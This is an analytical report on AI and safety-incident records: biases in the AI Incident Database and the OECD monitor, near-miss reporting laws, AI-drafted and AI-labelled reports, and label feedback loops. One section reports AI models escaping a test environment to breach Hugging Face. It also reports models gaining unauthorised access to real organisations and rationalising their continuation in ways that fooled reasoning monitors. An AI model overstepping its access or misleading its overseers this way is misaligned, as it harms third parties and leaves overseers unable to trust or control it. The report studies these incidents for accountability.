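No published study appears to have repeated Dillon and Tinsley's experiments with language models, or to have tested whether training on near-miss reports makes a model's advice riskier. The closest study is *Lessons from Luck* (2026), which examines AI agents that write lessons after a task and read them before the next one. In 256 artificial settings, an agent had already used either the more or the less reliable of two tools, and the researchers set whether that run succeeded. A model wrote a lesson from the run,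 and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool.

When the better tool had failed by chance, adding three sentences about decision quality to the lesson-writing instructions cut the share of sessions that chose the worse tool to 7.5%. This suggests developers can limit the influence of luck with fairly simple instructions. But the runs in this test either succeeded or failed, whereas a near miss is a success that contains a warning, and a model might handle near misses differently.

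Other research gives reason to suspect a problem but does not establish one. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), models playing slot machines sometimes concluded from a few chance results that small bets worked better.

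A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a model the failure data for a hazard, with or without a paragraph about a near miss, and ask whether to continue the operation. The paragraph could describe the near miss as a narrow escape in some trials and as a safe outcome in others. Running the same trials before and after fine-tuning on ASRS reports would show whether the survivors' accounts had changed the model's advice.

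## What do databases of AI incidents teach about AI risk?

Most entries in databases of AI incidents are based on news stories, whose writers learned of the event from a victim, a court filing or a company statement, whereas an ASRS report at least comes from someone who was there. A model trained on the AI entries learns about the failures that became public and that a news outlet chose to cover.

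### How the databases gather entries

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's AI mistakes and had no shared record like aviation's. Anyone can submit a public account of an AI failure, usually a news story. Editors review each submission before adding it and group all reports of the same event under one incident number. The database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, as McGregor (2026) told a US government workshop in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*.

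*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of March 2025. Most submitters had sent a single report, a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. A few people's interests therefore strongly influence what the database contains.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, runs a more automated system, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day,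 about 10 and about 30, so the monitor keeps between about 1% and 3% of the events it examines.

The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of coverage, and warns that the monitor is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. The monitor writes each summary when it adds the entry, so if investigators find the real cause six months later, the summary will probably still contain the early explanation.

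### What makes the news

Reporters tend to cover harm that is public, visible and easy to quote. They can print a chatbot's dangerous answer or show a robotaxi in a flooded road. If hiring software gives a few thousand applicants slightly lower scores, reporters have no image to show, and the applicants may never learn that software scored them.

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched both databases for harm to workers. The OECD monitor listed 600 such incidents in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024. The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents by keyword, read the results and kept 57. The two searches covered different places and periods, but an advisory AI could give very different answers about how often AI harms workers depending on which database it searched.

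The monitor had also marked 35% of its worker incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all its entries. In arts and entertainment the figure was 70%, so much of what a model could learn from these entries about AI and artists' jobs is prediction rather than a record of what has happened.

Trends in coverage are also hard to interpret. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Suppose health accounts for 100 of 1,000 stories. If coverage of everything else doubles, health's share falls from 10% to about 5%, even though AI in health is no safer.

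### What a model might conclude from 148 incidents

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026 into ten themes. The largest is scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, followed by political influence operations, with 25. The smallest is economic and employment harms, with 5.

Fourteen of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. After seeing reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around an election there, Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, looked more closely at the local press and then searched earlier coverage to see what the record would contain if it included incidents that foreign media had ignored. Only one entry concerns politics in India, which has roughly 900 times as many people. A model that divided entries by population would rate political deepfakes as more than 10,000 times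 as common in Kosovo as in India. Without the Kosovo entries, politics would drop from second place to joint sixth.

Kosovo is the clearest case, but a model could draw other doubtful conclusions from the same batch.

| Pattern in the batch | What a model might conclude | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 25 political entries concern Kosovo | Kosovo is a world centre of political deepfakes | An editor searched Kosovo's press |
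| Seven entries involve Waymo robotaxis and one involves a Tesla | Waymo's cars are more dangerous | The entries take no account of miles driven. The Tesla crash was fatal, while one Waymo entry is about vandals attacking the car |
| 11 of 19 entries about errors in formal records involve courts | Lawyers are unusually careless with AI | Opposing lawyers have reason to check citations, and judges publish their findings |
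| Only 5 entries concern economic harm | AI rarely harms workers or tenants | People often do not know that software affected their pay, job or rent |

The dates could also mislead a model. Only about 56 of the 148 incidents took place in the three months when the AIID added them, and a few date back to 2020 or 2021. A model that tallied new entries by month would count the editors' backlog as a rise in harmful incidents.

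Atherton warns readers not to treat these clusters as frequencies. But the warning is in a blog post, so a model given only the incident entries would not receive it.

The Kosovo search may still be the most informative part of the batch. One editor found this much by reading a small country's press carefully, which suggests that many similar incidents elsewhere are missing. The entries also describe techniques that could spread, such as fake airport videos of voters arriving from abroad (some for the politician Albin Kurti, others against), imitation television news and invented street interviews. Advisory AI could use these entries to tell election officials what to prepare for.

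### What counts as one incident?

Even with perfect news coverage, editors would have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. Paeth and colleagues, who include AIID editors, reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that timing, repetition, harm to society as a whole, and missing facts all make this difficult.

A count of AI incidents is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. In the Netherlands, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families who received childcare benefits. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when this incident started or ended, and that an editor could reasonably record one incident or a separate one for every family. The AIID has a single entry for it. In the 2026 batch, a moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord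 users and a delivery robot that hit a bus shelter each have one entry.

Repeated incidents are a growing problem because millions of people use the same few language models. If a chatbot gives thousands of them the same bad advice, the AI Incident Database (AIID) can record the first case and list others with the same cause and similar harm as "variants", but its editors will hear about few of the others.

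Some harms are hard to detect in any one person. YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether this hurt any particular viewer, but it could have damaged public trust in elections.

News reports also tend to leave out technical facts, such as which version of a model was running, and it is often impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI. One set of labels in the AIID accounts for this uncertainty by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeping the supporting passage. Developers who train on these labels should keep the "known" and "potential" marks, or the model would learn an annotator's guess as a fact.

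### Near misses in AI law

Reporting laws could supply what the news leaves out, but the main ones so far barely address near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions. The table also draws on a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, for New York's deadline and start date.

| Definition | What it covers | Near misses | Deadline |
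|---|---|---|---|
| AIID "incident" | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Included | None |
| OECD "incident" and "hazard" | Actual harm, and events that could plausibly lead to it | Included, as hazards | None |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Not included | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
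| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Three kinds of actual harm, plus a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so raises catastrophic risk | Only deception of this kind | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

One entry in the 2026 batch describes a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. This was a near miss, like the United flight that missed the mountain near Dulles. The AIID includes the robotaxi incident, but a similar event would not meet the EU definition because the car did not hit anything.

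There is a reasonable case for leaving near misses out of mandatory reporting. Sidhu and colleagues note that including them would mean more work for companies and the authorities that read the reports. Wei and Heim add in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that systems meant for learning usually need a different design from those meant for punishment, as the FAA found before it handed pilots' reports to NASA. AI has no widely adopted equivalent of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

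A serious incident in July 2026 showed how narrow the state reporting laws are. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. According to KQED, OpenAI said days later that its own models, which had escaped from a test environment, were responsible. LawAI, which analyses AI law, found it "far from clear" that the state laws required OpenAI to report this. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth, which covers deception, excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's reporting that the incident fell outside California's rules. The state's emergency office, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the law is not intended to cover all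 cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

California may tighten its AI rules. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new ones in September, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His office's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November.

Broader reporting duties would not necessarily give models more to learn from. The public cannot obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). Legislators and the governor can see them, though parts may be removed. The emergency office's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

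### Why developers disclose little

Developers know the most about why their systems fail, but they have good reasons not to share it. McGregor argues that a record of AI harms is also a record of possible lawsuits, since a plaintiff needs to show harm and can demand a company's internal documents. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. After that verdict, a company lawyer would probably advise engineers to be careful about what they write down.

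Governments could collect data on AI incidents themselves, as they do for air accidents and side effects of drugs. McGregor thinks this is politically difficult because the data could increase the liability of powerful companies. He recommends starting with security flaws, which are easier because companies and governments already share information about them. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of AI incidents and create a path to federal reporting.

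McGregor also advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record or to the training data drawn from it.

The AIID has sought responses from the developers and deployers of the systems involved, and its editors have tagged public ones since 2023. Richards and colleagues found tagged responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents, and for 5.8% of those added since this effort began. Pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting to ASRS, but developers who explain a failure may be helping someone to sue them.

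### How Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed

Some events reach the record only because a developer looked for them and published what it found. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so without the review they could not have told journalists about it.

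Anthropic's first account did not include a fourth incident, from January, which the company later found in a set of transcripts its search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed that the targets were part of a simulation. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements about its beliefs.

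This is the same problem as taking a pilot's or nurse's explanation at face value. Unlike most readers of incident reports, Anthropic could rerun a model from the middle of an incident with the evidence changed. When it made the simulation less believable, Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions, and stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Advisory AI that reads self-justifying reports could make the same mistake.

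A model trained in August would have learned that the main cause was a configuration error. A model that searches an archive today might find either account. The first supports isolating the test environment, while the second supports also changing how the model involved in the incident behaves. Anthropic recommends both measures and has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

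Outside investigators do not always get to answer the most important questions. Mission Local reports that the investigators OpenAI let in after the Hugging Face breach agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

### Tools that turn past incidents into advice

Some tools already use these records to warn people who are building or buying AI systems. The AIID's Risk Checklists find past incidents by a system's goal, method and how it might fail. Only 188 incidents had those labels when Paeth and colleagues described the feature, so a checklist could draw on about a quarter of the database.

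*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes how Trustible, an AI governance company that sponsors the AIID, finds incidents relevant to a customer's planned system without needing experts to label each one. Searching by product name works badly, because a popular model has incidents from many unrelated uses, while a relevant incident may involve a different product. Trustible therefore has a language model write a short statement of purpose for each incident, as it might have read before anything went wrong. It writes a similar statement for the planned system, then finds the incidents whose statements are closest in meaning. A company planning a coding assistant could learn that another firm's assistant had produced unlicensed code, even if the two products had nothing else in common.

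This seems a sensible way to search, but Kornilova and colleagues give no figures for how often the matches are relevant or how many relevant incidents the method misses. They warn that the generated statements may be wrong, and that finding no match does not mean there is no risk. The method could be particularly weak at finding deliberate misuse, because the purpose of a voice-cloning product is very different from that of a criminal who uses it for a scam. Scams are the largest theme in the 2026 batch.

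A test for missed risks would need harms from a source other than the news, such as a company's own log of complaints and faults. Researchers could then check how many of those harms the tool had warned about. Without such a test, users who receive a long, plausible list of past incidents would have trouble noticing what is missing from it.

### The case for news-based records

Richards and colleagues accept that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for the AIID to serve as the engineering resource its founder wanted. They argue that it is still valuable because it shows how companies, victims and lawmakers react when AI causes harm.

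Many incidents involving large technology companies drew little or no formal response, even though a clearly identified developer might be expected to make accountability easier. Incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to create the strongest demand for new laws. Tentative evidence also suggested that organisations got more substantial responses than individual users did. These findings are best treated as leads for further research, because only 48 responses were on file and a company that quietly fixed a fault would look as though it had done nothing.

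Selective news coverage matters less for studying public reactions to AI, because the relevant events are the ones the public heard about. An advisory AI could reasonably use the AI Incident Database (AIID) to tell a company which failures are likely to cause an outcry, though not which are most likely to happen.

News coverage can also support technical lessons when official investigators add their findings. Richards and colleagues cite a study by Macrae that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash. Macrae could draw on regulators' investigation reports, which do not exist for most AI incidents.

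Wei and Heim call the existing databases "good first steps", and for now the public has little else. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago after failing to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, reportedly also hit a Chicago bus shelter. The causes may have been different, and the AI Incident Database cannot show how often such robots hit glass. But a third company can now find both crashes in the database and test its own robots on bus shelters before deploying them.

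## How much of the record is already written or labelled by AI?

AI can draft a safety report, label it, write the later analysis, or find the event in the first place. At NASA, experienced analysts still code the ASRS reports, while the OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses language models for nearly every step. The evidence is uneven for records that fall between these two. The best measurement of AI drafting comes from complaints about financial companies, and the main study of AI-written analyses tested their quality but didn't measure how common they are.

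### AI-drafted reports

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated the share of AI-written text in 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, their estimate was about 1.5%, which they treat as false alarms. It rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

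The method does not try to decide who wrote any particular complaint. It compares word frequencies across thousands of them. The researchers started with older complaints, which people had written, and similar text from GPT-3.5, which favours different words. A new batch of complaints should then be a mixture of the two:

frequency in the batch = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

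Here α is the share of AI sentences in the new batch, and a program looks for the value that best fits the frequencies of many words at once. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 3% of sentences in the new batch, the estimate of α from that word alone would be 20%.

The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and AI complaints in known proportions. When the true AI share was 15%, the method estimated 17.1%, and when it was 17.5%, the method estimated 19.4%. These estimates are about two points too high, so the 17.7% probably corresponds to a true share of about 16%. But the method can miss AI text that people have edited heavily or that came from a model with a more human style, so Liang and colleagues suggest treating their estimates as a lower bound. The slower growth after August 2023 could therefore be real, or it could be the result of AI text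 becoming harder to detect.

The estimate is a share of sentences, so it would be the same whether AI wrote all of 18% of the complaints or half the sentences in 36% of them. AI use was also higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%). If AI drafting is just as uneven in incident reports, a model trained on them could treat differences in who uses a chatbot as differences in what happened.

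The 18% figure comes from consumer complaints and should not be applied to pilots or nurses. Someone who complains about a bank usually wants something from it, such as a refund, so they have a reason to make the complaint sound professional. A nurse filling in a hospital form has less to gain from polished prose and may not be allowed to paste patients' details into a public chatbot. The data also end in 2024, and AI use may have grown much since then.

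The study also estimates that AI had written or substantially changed about 24% of the text on one press release service. This is relevant to databases of AI incidents, which rely on news stories and therefore partly on company statements.

The closest figure for hospitals comes from Singapore General Hospital, where nursing supervisors who investigate falls and medication errors can describe their findings aloud to an AI tool, which drafts a structured report for them to correct. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (2026) reports that supervisors recorded using the tool for about 40% of eligible reports from January to March 2026. The true share may be higher, because supervisors noted their use in a separate log that was not designed to be complete. A missing entry did not prove that a supervisor had worked unaided, so the researchers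 could not form a reliable comparison group of recent reports written without AI, even though the hospital had built the tool in-house and was studying it closely.

The researchers used 75 reports from the previous summer for comparison instead. Reports written with the tool scored higher for completeness, at 13.6 against 11.8 out of a possible 18, and most of the gain was in explaining causes and describing actions. The tool prompts supervisors for causes and leaves a visible gap in the draft if they don't mention any. This is useful because many incident reports leave causes out. But a supervisor may fill the gap with a guess, and the researchers could not check accuracy because the tool keeps no recordings. No supervisor contributed to both sets of reports, so the volunteers who used the tool may already have been better at writing them.

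The reports also became more alike. The standard deviation fell from 475 words to 254 for length, and from 0.52 to 0.34 for quality scores. The researchers warn that standardised reports may lose unusual details that a reviewer could use.

Some companies also expect AI drafting to change the number of reports. InPhase's *One in three NHS staff have never reported a patient safety incident* promotes AI form-filling as "designed to deliver a 200% increase in near-miss reporting", which is a sales target, not a result.

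### AI-assigned labels and summaries

AI labels are easier to find than AI drafts, because organisations that label reports with AI often disclose it. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify each incident reported in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and rate its severity across ten categories of harm. MIT says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and advises users to check any trends through further analysis.

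MIT's description of the tracker gives no figure for this agreement, and a model could meet the standard while making more mistakes than the experts. If two experts each choose correctly between two labels 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the consensus is always right, a model that is right only 68% of the time will agree with it as often as the experts agree with each other. The model would make 32 mistakes in 100 reports, compared with 20 for each expert.

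The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,400 incidents and hazards in late November 2026. Its recent entries have a summary and an explanation of the label, both ending with the words "AI generated". This notice discloses more than most databases need to, but readers can't tell from it whether a person has checked the text, and some entries appear unchecked.

In one entry, dated 26 November, the software company SAP is considering at least 10,000 layoffs. The monitor labels this an incident, which by the OECD's definition requires actual harm, and the explanation treats the job losses as if they had happened. An entry from the next day, about a bank's forecast of AI job losses, is labelled a hazard, which seems right. Another entry from 27 November 2026 describes a surge in South Korean data breaches in "the first ten months of 2023", probably a mistake for 2026. A developer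 who trained a model on these entries would also be training it on another model's mistakes.

Models could also decide which reports belong together. AIID editors have traditionally done this by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that compares the meaning of a new report with every incident on file and suggests the closest matches. The right incident was among its first three suggestions for 98.2% of 475 test reports. When the program used only the report's title, that fell to 77.2%.

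This would save editors a lot of searching, but every report in the test belonged to an incident already on file, so the test did not show whether the program can recognise a new one. The two delivery robots that reportedly hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart would probably produce very similar news stories. If an editor accepted a suggested match between them, the two incidents would be recorded as one, and a developer counting incidents would never know. Russo and colleagues have not tested the program in the editors' work.

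Hospitals are starting to use AI labels as well. Stanford Medicine Children's Health used to give its staff a weekly 30-page document of near misses and other safety reports. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Uncovering Patient Safety Trends with AI*, GPT-4o now lists the separate problems in these reports and sorts them into categories. Early versions confused recommendations with facts, but after revisions, safety officers accepted 93% of the problems it listed. The model assigned the right broad category 91% of the time and the right subcategory 83%.

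The model found two or three times as many problems as staff had found by hand. That is probably an improvement, but it makes the new totals hard to compare with the old ones. The model also influenced the categories, because staff chose them from several versions it had proposed. The hospital plans to add AI-generated content to its daily safety reports.

### AI-written analyses

Even a specialist may not be able to tell that AI wrote an analysis already on file. Hölzing, Rumpf and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents*, tested this with 12 reports from a German anaesthesia incident-reporting system. An anaesthetist trained in incident analysis and ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, each reviewed all 12 reports. Two experts then read the 24 reviews in random order. They knew that AI had written half of them, but not which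 half.

One expert mistook 6 of the 12 AI reviews for human work and the other mistook 5, which gives the study's headline figure of 45.8% (11 of 24 judgements). The second expert averaged 98% confidence in those five wrong answers. The experts also graded each review on the German school scale, where 1 is very good and 6 is a fail.

| Quality | Average grade, human reviews | Average grade, ChatGPT reviews |
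|---|---|---|
| Language | 3.13 | 2.92 |
| Apparent expertise | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Logic | 2.79 | 2.96 |
| Overall | 3.17 | 3.12 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though a study of 12 cases could easily miss a real one. The experts recognised most of the human reviews (80% according to the paper's abstract, 11 out of 12 according to its results). Across both kinds of review, they were correct about 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hölzing and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they describe telling the two kinds apart as "difficult to impossible".

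The test was also fairly easy for ChatGPT. The cases were simple, and the reviews were short lists of key points, which reveal little of a writer's style. The experts judged whether a review seemed expert and logical, but nobody checked whether it had identified what went wrong. A newer model would probably be harder to spot, and someone reading an old case file would have no warning that half of the reviews came from AI.

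Some hospitals have begun to record AI's involvement in safety events. Duke Health is adding a flag to its safety reporting system that staff can use when AI may have contributed to an event, such as a wrong dose, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The flag does not show whether AI helped write the report, which would need a provenance label.

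### Events that AI finds

Software security shows how AI can add to a record by searching for problems instead of relying on people's reports. Companies and researchers list the flaws they discover in a shared public catalogue. In June 2026, FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected about 66,000 new entries for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). That was already well above its original forecast, mostly because AI tools had begun to find flaws on their own.

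Even the new forecast was much too low. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

As with hospital reports, a higher count does not necessarily mean more events, because many of the flaws may have existed long before AI found them.

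The steady 1.4% exploited share is more surprising. If AI had mostly found trivial flaws, that share should have dropped by about half. Instead, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400. AI may be finding flaws that are just as useful to attackers as those people find. Attackers may also be using AI to exploit more of what is published. The totals cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they are evidence against dismissing the extra entries as noise. A model trained on the whole catalogue would also get far more examples from 2026 than from any earlier year, with extra weight on the kinds of flaws that AI tools are good at finding.

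AI may also be able to write incident reports in hospitals, where staff never report most of the harm that reviewers find in patients' records. In *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Patient Safety Incident Reporting in Finland*, Annevirta and Saarenpää gave GPT-4o the records of 21 patients whose diagnosis codes already pointed to an adverse event, and asked it to write incident reports. One doctor rated the reports, on average, 4.86 out of 5 for correctness and 4.38 for completeness. However, the model had trouble separating harm caused by treatment from other medical problems, and wrote reports about both.

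A tool like this could recover events that almost never appear in staff reports, such as fluid overload. But if it also filed reports about illnesses unrelated to care, the hospital would replace one distortion with another. A report written from a patient's chart, without a human reporter, can include what doctors and nurses entered but not what a nurse noticed and never wrote down.

### Do people correct the AI before they file?

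How much these errors matter depends partly on whether people correct them. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (2024) describes a system designed to help people do so. The researchers trained a classifier on reports from an American hospital's maternity units, using the seven most common types of event. Their proposed reporting form shows the two most likely types and highlights the words that most influenced the classifier, so that the reporter can judge whether its choice makes sense.

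The classifier's first choice was right for 95 of 126 test reports (75.4%). It was right 84% of the time when at least one highlighted word was relevant to the type it had chosen, and 52% of the time when none was. Irrelevant highlights such as "our" and "handle" are therefore a useful warning. But 15 of the classifier's 31 mistakes came with relevant highlights, so someone who checked only the reports with irrelevant ones would miss nearly half of the errors. In one case, the classifier highlighted "pitocin", a drug, and "pump", and classified the report as a medication problem when the hospital had labelled it an equipment problem.

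The researchers designed the form but did not test it with hospital staff, so the study has no acceptance rate (the share of AI suggestions that people file without changing them). The best figures come from a related task, in which AI drafts replies to patients' messages and a doctor or nurse decides what to send. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three trials with real patients, staff used between 12% and 20% of the drafts, and in a later phase of one trial they used 35.8%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of 19.4% among 75 health workers in New York.

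People who use an AI draft don't necessarily accept all of it. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another, doctors tended to keep the AI's polite phrases and rewrite the medical content. If nurses and pilots treated AI-drafted incident reports the same way, the record would contain a lot of AI phrasing but relatively few facts that the AI had supplied.

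They may not, because a patient will read the message and may act on it, while an incident report may disappear into a database. People who edit a draft can also miss its errors. Healthcare Innovation reports that Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors at MedStar Health, told a panel in March 2026 that 75% of physicians in a simulation had missed an error in an AI-drafted message. If reporters also missed 75% of the maternity classifier's errors, about 18% of the labels they filed would be wrong, compared with about 25% if nobody checked. That might still be better than what hospitals have now, because people also choose labels inconsistently.

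Other research on clinical notes is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But *For the record* warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page.

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a computer's suggestion too readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the studies that found it had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. This is a good reason to expect more care from a safety officer than from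 an online worker. A nurse at the end of a shift is harder to predict, because they know the work well but may not care how the form is categorised.

Explanations do not reliably help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even when researchers had deliberately made it give wrong answers. Only two of the six studies that tested effects on safety found a benefit, and both used designs meant to make people stop and think or compare opposing arguments.

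A high acceptance rate can mean that the AI's labels are good. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made their own diagnosis from an image before seeing the AI's. When the two differed, they switched to the AI's answer in 395 of 499 cases, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were right only 31.7% of the time. The researchers could calculate these rates because they knew the correct diagnoses. A hospital whose staff accepted 79% of AI labels would need someone to independently classify a sample of the reports to find out whether the labels were good or the staff had stopped reading them.

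People may be more willing to use AI when they can check its answer quickly. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration, who assess reports of side effects from medicines, were slow to accept AI tools, according to *Trust but Verify*. They were most sceptical about using AI to judge whether a drug had caused the harm. Even with just two possible answers to that question, three human judges all agreed on only 61% of reports. The reviewers were more interested in a tool for finding duplicate reports, because they can confirm a duplicate fairly easily by comparing the two. Checking a suggested cause may take a full investigation, so a busy reviewer is more likely to miss a wrong cause than a wrong duplicate.

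## Does training on AI-written analyses make the record less accurate?

No published study appears to have followed a real incident database while a model labels or analyses reports, people file its work, and developers train the next model on the result. The available evidence, from mathematical models, laboratory experiments on other kinds of data, and an analysis of police patrols, suggests that the record can become less accurate. How much less depends mainly on whether the AI's errors are random or all in the same direction, and on how much new material people produce without the AI.

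For many databases, models are probably not yet learning from analyses that other models wrote. A model trained on ASRS labels, for example, still learns from the work of NASA's analysts. But a hospital can expose a model to another model's labels without any training, by including them in the prompt. Krifors and colleagues began by prompting their model with examples from the Swedish region's archive of labelled reports. If an earlier model had assigned those labels, the new one would have learned from them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mylius that used language models to suggest causes from AI incident reports. Analyses like these could end up as training material.

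### A simple model of the label loop

Suppose a hospital gives each report a label for its main cause, and one of the labels is "individual error". Let p be the share of this year's reports with that label, h the share that staff would give it if they worked unaided, and a the acceptance rate. A model trained on this year's labels suggests "individual error" for a share g(p) of next year's reports. Next year's share will be

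next year's p = (1 − a)h + a·g(p)

The first term covers the reports that people label for themselves, and the second covers those where they accept the model's suggestion.

If the model reproduces the proportions it learned, g(p) = p. Starting from p = h = 0.6, with staff accepting 80% of suggestions, next year's share is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.6. The share stays at 0.6 whatever the acceptance rate.

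Now suppose the model favours whichever label is more common, according to the rule

g(p) = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

This squares the odds. When 60% of reports are labeled "individual error", the odds of that label are 1.5 to 1, so the model suggests it at odds of 2.25 to 1, or for 69% of reports. The label's share next year is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.67. The next model trains on reports with that 67% share and suggests the label for 81% of reports, which raises the share again.

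| Year | Share labelled "individual error" if staff accept 80% of suggestions | Share if staff accept 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 63% |
| 2 | 77% | 64% |
| 3 | 85% | 65% |
| Long run | 91% | 65% |

The events and the unaided judgement of staff are the same every year, but a manager who saw only the labels would think carelessness was spreading. At an acceptance rate of 20%, roughly what several trials of AI-drafted replies to patients found, the share would settle at 63%, which few people would notice.

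This is an illustration, and nobody has measured g for a real incident database. It also assumes that staff are equally likely to accept good and bad suggestions. If they mostly reject the bad ones, the drift will be smaller.

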